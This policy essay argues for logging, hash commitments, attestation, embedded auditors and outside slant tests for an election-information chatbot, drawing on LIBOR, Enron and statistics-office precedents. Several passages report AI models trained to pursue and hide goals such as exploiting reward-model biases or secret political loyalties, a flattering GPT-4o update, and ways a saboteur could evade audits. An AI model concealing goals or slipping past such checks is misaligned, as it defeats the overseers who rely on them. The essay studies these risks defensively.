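Britain offers the best evidence on the harm from pre-release access. Until 2017, ministers, advisers and officials could see figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) a day early. The number of people with early access to the GDP figures rose from about 10 in 2006 to about 50 by 2015. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, studied the pound's exchange rate against the dollar from 2012 to 2019. For three of the four ONS releases that moved the market, the pound began shifting about 30 minutes before publication, in the direction that matched the figures. This early movement made up about 42 percent of the total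 price movement, and it shrank significantly after early access ended. The study doesn't identify anyone who leaked or traded, but leaks are the most likely explanation.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) tightened its controls on early access to its statistics in March 2017. Three months later, John Pullinger, the national statistician, judged that the controls weren't working and that early access did public trust more harm than good. His letter, *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (Pullinger, 2017), stopped the practice from July 1. The ONS still makes exceptions, such as one for the Bank of England in March 2026, but publishes each one.

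Other British departments have kept pre-release access. The Department for Education's *Pre-release access (England)* gives ministers and their political advisers figures up to 24 hours early, and the Ministry of Justice's *Pre release access* (2026) allowed up to five days for a study of addiction treatment. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Release Practice Policy* (2026) argues that early access lets ministers answer questions about policies they are democratically responsible for. That is a fair reason to brief a minister at the moment of publication, but a weak reason to give political advisers the figures a day early.

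### How banks moved LIBOR

Firms can also manipulate a widely trusted number, as they did with the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), which represented the interest rate large banks would pay to borrow from one another. Financial contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

In its *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, explained how banks set Libor. Every day, each bank on a panel estimated the interest rate it would have to pay to borrow just before 11 a.m. For the dollar rate, the calculation took estimates from 16 banks, dropped the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the rest. The estimates were judgments, so a bank could submit one without having borrowed anything that day.

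The same banks held contracts whose value depended on the result. One Barclays trader described a position of about $80 billion. On three-month contracts of that size, a change of 0.01 percentage points is worth about $2 million. If a bank's estimate was among the eight that counted, shifting it by 0.01 points would move the average by an eighth as much, which would be worth about $250,000 on the same position.

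Traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates for a high or low number. The regulator counted at least 173 such requests for the dollar rate between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 of them with the bank's estimates and found that about 70 percent of the estimates fit the request, 14 percent did not and the rest were unclear. Some would have fit by chance, but the messages leave little doubt that submitters were adjusting estimates to suit traders. In March 2006, a submitter told a trader who wanted a low rate, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting," meaning 4.90 percent instead of 4.91.

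Publishing each bank's estimates every day did not stop the manipulation, because a difference of 0.01 points looked like ordinary disagreement. During the financial crisis, publication created a new reason to cheat, because journalists took Barclays' high estimates as a sign that it was short of cash. Managers therefore told the submitters to lower them. Barclays had no specific controls on its estimates until December 2009, and its compliance department failed to deal with three internal warnings in 2007 and 2008.

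Averaging many banks' estimates protected the rate less than it should have, because traders at different firms helped each other. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* on Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), other banks and brokers sent RBS at least 81 written requests about its estimates for the yen rate. An RBS trader also used two sham trades to pay a broker more than £12,000.

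The Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million. Its *RBS fined £87.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* notes that RBS would have paid £125 million if it had not settled early. British and American regulators had together fined three banks more than $2.6 billion by February 2013.

Criminal cases were harder. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of former traders Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. As 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains, the trial judges had told jurors that an estimate influenced by trading interests could not be genuine, when the jurors should have decided that question. A rule that requires only an honest opinion is hard to enforce, because prosecutors have to prove what somebody was thinking.

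IOSCO (2013), the international organization of securities regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, a benchmark's administrator should anchor it in real transactions, rank the kinds of evidence in advance, and explain with each result how far it relied on judgment. The administrator should give notice before a major change of method, invite comments, and publish the comments and its replies. It should also keep records for five years. The principles are binding only if national regulators adopt them.

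Britain's Financial Conduct Authority concluded that LIBOR could not be based on real transactions because banks made too few of the underlying loans. LIBOR ended on September 30, 2024. FX News Group's *FCA confirms the end of LIBOR* names SONIA for sterling and SOFR for dollars as replacements. Both are based on actual overnight loans, so anyone trying to manipulate them has to make real trades at bad prices.

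For an AI truth source, a dated document is the closest equivalent to a transaction. An operator's instruction to call evidence "disputed" is more like a bank's estimate. It needs the most scrutiny because an honest operator and one captured by a government or firm could both defend it.

### Rules for changing an AI system

A chatbot answers all day, so its answers have no release dates, and the rules have to apply to changes in the system instead. The basic tool is a public log of every change to the model, the system prompt, the source list or the filters. Each entry should give the time, the old and new versions, the reason, who asked for the change and who approved it. After America.gov's chatbot began refusing questions about the 2020 election, people could have used such a log to find out within minutes whether anybody had changed its instructions.

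An entry should also report the change's effect, as American statistical agencies must when they change a method. BallotDesk could keep a fixed list of 300 questions, ask each one 20 times before and after a change, and publish the answers that differ. An edit that looks harmless, such as "avoid speculation about elections," might make the system refuse questions about certified results.

The second tool is notice. The periods below are suggestions for BallotDesk.

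| Change | Notice | What BallotDesk publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another model | 30 days | The exact version, the reason and the test answers that changed |
| Edit to the system prompt or a filter | 14 days | The old and new wording |
| Adding or dropping a source | 14 days | The source's owner and the reason |
| New version of a page already in use | 14 days, during which the old copy stays in use | Both versions side by side |
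| New page from an approved source | None | An automatic entry with a dated copy |
| Emergency fix | None | A full entry within 24 hours |

In the last month of an election campaign, only new pages and emergency fixes would be allowed. Advance notice of a change also gives a minister time to lobby against it, so the commission should publish every comment it receives, including those from officials, as IOSCO asks benchmark administrators to do.

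Emergencies need a faster route because a wrong polling-station address can't stay up for two weeks. To prevent abuse, an emergency fix should lapse after seven days unless it has gone through the normal process. It should also never make the system refuse to state a settled fact on the mandate's list. Similarly, the ONS publishes a letter about each exception to its ban on early access.

Every change, including an emergency fix, should need two people's approval. The software can enforce this by loading a new prompt only if it has two digital signatures. But two engineers who work for the same owner are a weak check on changes that owner wants, such as the edits that moved Grok's answers in the direction Musk wanted. At a firm, one signature should come from the senior employee whom outside trustees protect from dismissal. At BallotDesk, one should come from the contractor and the other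 from a member of the commission's staff whom the minister can't dismiss.

Finally, owners and officials should not preview answers to sensitive questions. Testers have to check a new model's answers about the last election before it launches, but the interior minister does not need to see them. The operator should keep a list of everyone with early access, as British statistical offices do, and publish it. An owner who is legally liable for the system can reasonably ask whether its answers defame people or leak private data. Staff can answer without showing the owner the system's replies about politicians.

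### What operators publish today

No large operator follows all of these rules, although some publish more than others. Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. In 2025, after a fuller version leaked, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the published text left out instructions for tools such as web search. The published text also doesn't cover products that other companies build on Claude, since those companies write their own prompts.

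xAI's public record of Grok's prompts has had gaps too, since by the company's own account the "MechaHitler" instructions came from separate code.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish behavior specifications, which describe how their models should act and help guide training. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and keeps earlier versions online. Anthropic published a long "constitution" for Claude in January 2026, though it doesn't apply to some of the company's specialized models. Outsiders can use these documents to compare how a model behaves with how its developer says it should, and the two don't always match. OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish the full system prompts of their consumer chatbots.

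Notice of changes is rarer still. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to announce even small updates in future. The flattery was accidental, but OpenAI's own tests had missed a shift that users noticed almost immediately. A deliberate shift on a single subject would be much harder to notice.

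### Committing to a prompt with a hash

An operator can rewrite its own log, so outsiders need a way to detect backdated entries. A cryptographic hash function provides one by turning any text into a short code. Anyone can recalculate the code from the text, but nobody can practically recover the text from the code or find a second text with the same code.

A toy version of this numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, ignores spaces and starts a running total at zero. For each letter, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last four digits. For the word "always," the total after A is 1. After L it is 1 × 31 + 12 = 43, and after W it is 43 × 31 + 23 = 1356. The next A makes it 42037, which is shortened to 2037. The two complete prompts below differ by one word.

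| System prompt | Code |
|---|---|
| Always cite the audit | 7136 |
| Never cite the audit | 7229 |

Suppose BallotDesk publishes the code 7136 on Monday and reveals its prompt on Friday. If the revealed text is "Never cite the audit," anyone who does the arithmetic gets 7229 and knows this is not the prompt from Monday.

The toy function has only 10,000 possible codes, so a cheat could easily find another prompt that gives 7136. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible codes. The SHA-256 code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a period added at the end, it begins with ef537f25.

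The operator also needs to attach a long random number to a secret prompt before calculating its code. Otherwise, someone who guessed the wording could confirm the guess. The operator reveals the number along with the text.

Outsiders should keep copies of the codes, so the operator can't replace them or show different logs to different people. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch fake versions of the digital certificates that identify websites. For BallotDesk, a university library and two newspapers could each store the daily code at almost no cost.

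### Proving which system is running

A hash proves that a text existed on a certain date, but not that the operator used it. BallotDesk's contractor could publish the hash of an honest prompt and give the model a different prompt.

Attestation is meant to close this gap. A secure processor calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. Before sending a question, the user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with the public log. If they don't match, the device sends nothing.

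Apple has used this method since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its devices' AI requests. Google announced a comparable system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and recent Nvidia chips allow large models to run under similar protection. So the technique works at commercial scale, but so far it has mainly been used to keep users' data private. To protect the truth of answers, the signed package would also have to cover the model's weights, system prompt, filters and source list. As of late 2026, no major public chatbot appears to offer users this protection.

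In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers. An attacker with those keys can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and this weakness matters more here than in most uses because the system must guard against its own operator, who may well have that access. A designer who distrusts both the operator and the government would therefore put the servers in a data center that neither controls.

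When people use a chatbot through a web browser, the operator's own website supplies the code that would do the checking, so they would need an app or browser extension from someone else. Even a perfect attestation would show only that the system is the one inspectors saw, and that system could still be slanted.

For BallotDesk, hashes are worth adopting immediately, and attestation is worth a trial. Meanwhile, an auditor with a copy of the logged system could ask both the copy and the public service the same questions, several hundred times each. A persistent difference in the answers would suggest that the contractor is running a different system, though the test could miss changes that affect only the answers to questions the auditor didn't ask.

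### Secrecy, speed and volume

Operators object that publishing everything would help people misuse their systems. This is a good reason to keep some filters secret. A list of the exact phrases that block instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, would help someone get around the filter. The argument is weaker for system prompts, which users often extract anyway, and it hardly applies to instructions about elections or crime figures. An operator could keep security rules in a sealed part of the log, publish their hashes and show the text to an outside auditor. The auditor would also have to check that each sealed rule is about security, because an operator could hide a political instruction by filing it there.

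Another objection is that AI systems change too often for notice periods to work. A search-based system may take in thousands of new pages a day, and a two-week wait would make it useless for news. Statistical agencies handle a smaller version of this problem by separating routine revisions from changes of method. An AI operator could likewise publish its rule for choosing pages, apply the rule automatically and give notice only when it changes the rule. This is still slower than most technology firms are used to, and a firm competing on news might reasonably choose shorter notice periods than BallotDesk. But it could still publish each change to its instructions as soon as it makes it, which takes little effort.

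The objection about length is the hardest to answer. A large operator might make hundreds of changes a week and could easily bury an important one among them. The manipulation of LIBOR, for example, continued for years even though anybody could look up the banks' daily estimates. Software can do most of the reading if the log uses a standard format. It could alert journalists whenever an entry mentions a politician or changes an answer on the fixed list of questions. The operator should also have to put changes that affect the mandate in a separate short list, and each month an auditor should check a random sample of the remaining entries for any that belonged on it.

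## Auditing the system from the inside

A monthly check of BallotDesk's log would catch an entry in the wrong list but would miss a change that the contractor never logged or logged with a false reason. To find those changes, someone has to read the contractor's internal messages and working files and, where possible, examine the model itself. Companies have given outside accountants similar access to their books for more than a century, though some of those accountants failed badly.

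### What Enron taught accountants

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its aggressive accounting. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. One of Andersen's in-house experts had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed the expert from Enron's business.

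That November, Enron admitted overstating its profits by $586 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. Independent directors must hire the auditor and set its pay. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, and a firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the past year.

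Consulting fees may have been a smaller part of the problem than audit fees. In a 2002 study, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail, though other researchers did link such fees to weaker accounts. Andersen's $25 million audit fee alone gave it enough reason to keep Enron happy, and companies still pay their own auditors.

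The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Most of its funding comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers. In 39 percent of the audits its inspectors examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 percent in 2023. The figure for the four largest firms was 20 percent. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Inspection still probably helps. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the board had begun inspecting their auditors, which suggests they trusted the numbers more.

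### METR's staff at Anthropic

AI companies began letting outside evaluators into their offices in the fall of 2026, after autonomous OpenAI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack because it arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model.

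On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit METR. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). As in its earlier evaluations, METR is unpaid, and it accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

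METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic decides what falls into these categories.

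Auditors had weaker terms in earlier reviews. When METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though Anthropic made no redactions.

The first big test of the new terms came on November 5. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." METR could also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested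 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as written, so an outsider could not have faulted it. METR found the problem by comparing what the company said publicly with what it said internally. An auditor of a truth source could likewise compare a public explanation, such as "we updated the chatbot to improve accuracy", with the messages staff exchanged before the update.

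METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and explains that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

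That table is about as much as an auditor can do when so much is missing. METR (2026) had only five redactions to judge when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March. It thought all five were reasonable, but pointed out that one passage labeled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. An audit of political answers should need far fewer redactions than an audit of research speed, because the instructions a chatbot follows on elections would hardly help a rival build a better model.

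### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
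- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of post-training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

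Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce concedes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and they see a handful of models and selected tests. They may ask for more, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

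Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

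Those messages would matter even more in an audit for capture. Regulators relied largely on what Barclays traders wrote to the people who submitted the rates to prove that the bank had manipulated LIBOR. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, add a second obstacle by barring Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps office rumors out of a public report, but it could also keep out an engineer's account of a phone call in which the owner's assistant asked for a softer answer about the owner. If no document recorded the call, only the firm under suspicion could confirm it.

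None of the announced assessments covers political or commercial slant. The reviews on METR's *Updates* page concern dangerous abilities, monitoring, AI research and loss of control. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest, with the claim that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low." Such misalignment would presumably include a model that someone had secretly trained to serve them. The discussion fits on one page of a chapter more than 60 pages long. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that chapter using only Anthropic's written report.

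### Searching for a planted goal

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested a version of the question of whether an auditor with full access could find a loyalty deliberately trained into a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Researchers invented 52 biases for the reward models that grade answers during post-training, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a Claude model on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from the reward models, including by exploiting their biases.

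Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and failed. Four teams are a tiny sample, and the training data included documents that openly described the biases. Someone hiding a real loyalty would try to keep such documents from an auditor.

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent investigating the same model found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when another agent pooled the results of many parallel attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Its agent did best with tools that put many varied questions to the model. Tools for reading a model's internal workings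 sometimes helped, but less. Hidden behaviors were harder to detect in models that had learned them from example conversations than in models that had learned them from documents, and harder still in models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Training data helped people when it described the goal, and varied questioning helps when the behavior occurs often enough for the questions to trigger it. Most of that questioning would miss a loyalty that affects only answers about one minister, in one language, in the month before an election.

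These experiments may also overstate how well auditors can detect tampering. In the original game, the teams knew there was something to find. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces in its internal activity that reveal the subject even on unrelated text. The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training, which a careful saboteur would surely do.

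So a clean audit should reassure people only a little. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and an audit detects such loyalties with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is 0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d). If d is 42 percent, the chance falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. If d is 13 percent, it falls only to about 9 percent. Even if d is 75 percent, a chance of nearly 3 percent remains.

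An auditor would do better to look for the people who trained a loyalty into the system as well as for the loyalty itself. Someone has to write the training examples, instruct the human raters and pay for the run, and this work normally leaves records, though one employee working with AI agents would leave fewer. The weights are still worth searching, but in most cases of capture the change would probably be somewhere easier to read, such as the system prompt.

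### Terms for an audit of a truth source

The table sets the two best-described AI arrangements beside the rules for American company audits. The last column suggests terms for BallotDesk.

| Choice | Company audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | BallotDesk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The client's independent directors | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | A lottery among qualified auditors |
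| Who pays | The client | METR's donors and public grants | Transluce itself, except for computing | The audit pool |
| What the auditor sees | Whatever records the audit requires | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | A few models, selected tests and documents | Prompts, filters, sources, logs and staff messages about answers |
| Who can redact | Nobody, but the opinion is short and the working papers stay private | Anthropic, in set categories | OpenAI, on request | The commission, for personal data and security only, with appeal to a judge |
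| Who publishes | The client, with its accounts | METR | Transluce, on released models only | The auditor, on a fixed date |

BallotDesk's contractor runs a foreign developer's model, so it can't show an auditor the weights or the training data. The contract should require the developer to open its records of any custom training done for BallotDesk. For the rest of the model's training, the commission would have to rely on outside testing.

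Staff messages are the most delicate records to audit because they contain private matters, and people who know that an auditor reads them will switch to phone calls. The auditor could search only messages about answers within the mandate, and interview each engineer with editing rights privately once a year. If an engineer describes an unrecorded request, the auditor should be free to publish it as an allegation after giving the accused 14 days to reply.

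Rotating auditors keeps them from becoming too dependent on the organization they audit, but it loses some of their knowledge of how that organization works. The European Union makes most listed companies change audit firms after ten years, with extensions, while the United States rotates only the lead partners. The PCAOB considered requiring companies to change firms in 2011 but gave up after companies and their auditors resisted. An AI system changes so much in a year that an auditor's knowledge of it is soon out of date, so the three-year assignments suggested earlier would lose less useful knowledge than they would in accounting.

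The American rule on changing auditors is worth copying almost word for word for AI evaluators. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the auditor files a letter stating whether it agrees with that description. AI companies face no equivalent rule. If an operator ended an evaluator's access the week before a critical report, such a rule would make the operator explain the decision publicly and let the evaluator respond.

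### Who could capture the auditors

An operator can influence auditors without paying them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially and too dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside.

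Few people know how to audit frontier models, though, and most of them know each other, so a strict ban on such ties might leave nobody to do the work. METR's recent record is also evidence against Gyges's unqualified "no." In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The November review also contradicted the company. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it depends less on any one company's goodwill than it did, except for access.

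Commercial ties are easier to prevent. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture, which began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, as an evaluator with less access than METR. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large firms. Nobody has shown that this business affects Accenture's evaluations, but a rule modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley would bar it from both evaluating Anthropic and running the joint business. Goodfire has a different tie. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down.

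Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a legal right to be there, which METR lacks, and even they can grow too close to the bank. A 2009 review led by Columbia professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Another risk is that inspectors may go to work for the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

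Congress is considering whether the government should take over some of this work. As of early December 2026, three main proposals would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer. None is law. They differ in how close the government would get to the companies:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
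- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators work without a license. EconoTimes reports that the company also plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

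A license would let a regulator bar incompetent or dishonest evaluators, much as Gujarat could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it would also let the regulator exclude critics. Government evaluators would have the legal right of entry that METR lacks. But they would work for a department whose head the president can dismiss, and after *Slaughter* the president can almost certainly dismiss the head of any regulator inside it too. An evaluator sent to look for weapons risks could also report on the model's political answers, such as whether it calls the 2020 election fair.

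Congress designed the PCAOB, an audit regulator, to be independent of accountants, but the board has little protection from the government, and control of it can change quickly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the board's members, must be able to remove them at will. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. That July, the board's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman. In January 2026, the SEC filled four of the five seats with new members, and the board's budget for the year fell by about 9 percent. A new administration may reasonably want different regulators, and these changes don't prove that inspections have become softer.

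For AI truth sources, the law should therefore let government evaluators examine only the dangers that justify their access, and forbid them to report on or discuss a model's answers about politics. Separate auditors would then have to check for capture. One body could license these auditors on published criteria, with appeal to a court, while the lottery assigned them and they published their own reports. To suppress a finding about BallotDesk, a minister would have to influence the licensing body, the lottery and the auditors, although pressure on the licensing body alone might still make auditors cautious.

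## Testing for slant from the outside

Auditors need the operator's permission, or a law, to inspect a system from the inside, but anyone can question a public chatbot. Outside tests can establish that the answers favor one side, though not who ordered a change or why. Evidence of slant gives auditors, journalists and courts a reason to look for an order. Economists have long used similar tests on governments whose figures they could not inspect.

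### How outsiders checked official figures

*Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) measured Argentina's inflation using prices collected independently of INDEC, the national statistics office. From October 2007 to March 2011, software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the prices on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day. Cavallo combined these prices with the official weights for each category of goods. Online prices rose by an average of 20.14 percent a year, while the official index for the same categories rose by 8.38 percent.

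Cavallo applied the same method in four other countries and got results close to the official ones, which suggests that the gap in Argentina didn't come from using supermarket websites to measure inflation. In Chile the online rate was 3.00 percent and the official rate 3.19 percent. In Venezuela, where prices were rising even faster than in Argentina, the rates were 27.43 and 29.38 percent. In Argentina the gap also persisted when he switched to a different supermarket or to a basket of 45 basic foods.

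The two Argentine series rose and fell together, so testing only for strange movements in the official index would have missed the problem. The government also could not easily interfere with Cavallo's data. It could pressure the shops in INDEC's secret sample once it knew their names, but a supermarket could hardly show false prices to Cavallo's software without showing them to its customers.

Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, used satellites for a similar purpose in his 2022 study *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* Places usually emit more light at night as their economies grow, and a government can't edit the satellite images. Martínez found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so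 a true rate of 3 percent would be reported as roughly 4. Light is a crude measure, and the method can't prove that any one country's figure is false. But differences in street lighting can't easily explain why the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate.

Both studies compared a source with something its controller could not alter, and both checked that comparison in places where there was less reason to suspect cheating. Someone testing an AI truth source can compare its answers with three things: a dated public record, its own answers when the question names the other side, and the answers of older versions or rival systems. The public record is best for settled facts. Comparison with rival systems is the least reliable, because they may rely on the same slanted sources.

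### Running a test

Suppose a university wants to test BallotDesk, and the two main parties in its country are the Greens, who govern, and the Blues. The procedure has seven steps.

1. **Choose the topics before seeing any answers.** The list should come from the published mandate and include subjects the interior minister would rather avoid. It should also include dull ones, such as office opening hours, to play the part that Chile played for Cavallo. If accuracy falls on everything, the system has probably just got worse.
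2. **Write the questions.** One set of paired prompts could be "An audit under a Green government found 12,000 duplicate voters. How serious is that?" and the same question about a Blue government. The test also needs factual questions with answers on record, half of them embarrassing to each party and about equally hard.
3. **Fix the scoring rule.** The university writes down what counts as correct, evasive or slanted, and publishes a hash of the rule and the questions. It can later prove that it didn't choose them to suit the results, and the contractor can't train the system on them in the meantime.
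4. **Ask each question many times.** Each attempt should start a new conversation, and the tester should record which model answered. This can take some work. When safeguards in Anthropic's programming tool flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model answered instead, and the tool noted the switch only in a separate log, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.
5. **Vary the language and location.** Researchers who asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy were told that it is not generally considered one. In Chinese, the answer was that it depends on the definition, as ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports.
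6. **Count refusals separately.** Imagine that BallotDesk answers 95 of 100 questions that embarrass the Blues and 60 of 100 that embarrass the Greens, and that every answer it gives is correct. Its accuracy is perfect for both parties, and only the 5 and 40 refusals reveal the slant.
7. **Repeat the test after every change.** The tester should score the old answers again with the same grader as the new ones. In June 2026, a small change to how Anthropic processed answers for grading shifted the scores of models that had not themselves changed.

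### What the Oversight Board found

Meta's Oversight Board ran one of the largest tests of this kind, reported in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it questioned ten models from six developers. The Board chose five places that punish people for criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it made seven kinds of request about each of four leaders or institutions, and repeated every request five times. Some requests failed for technical reasons, which left 13,524 answers.

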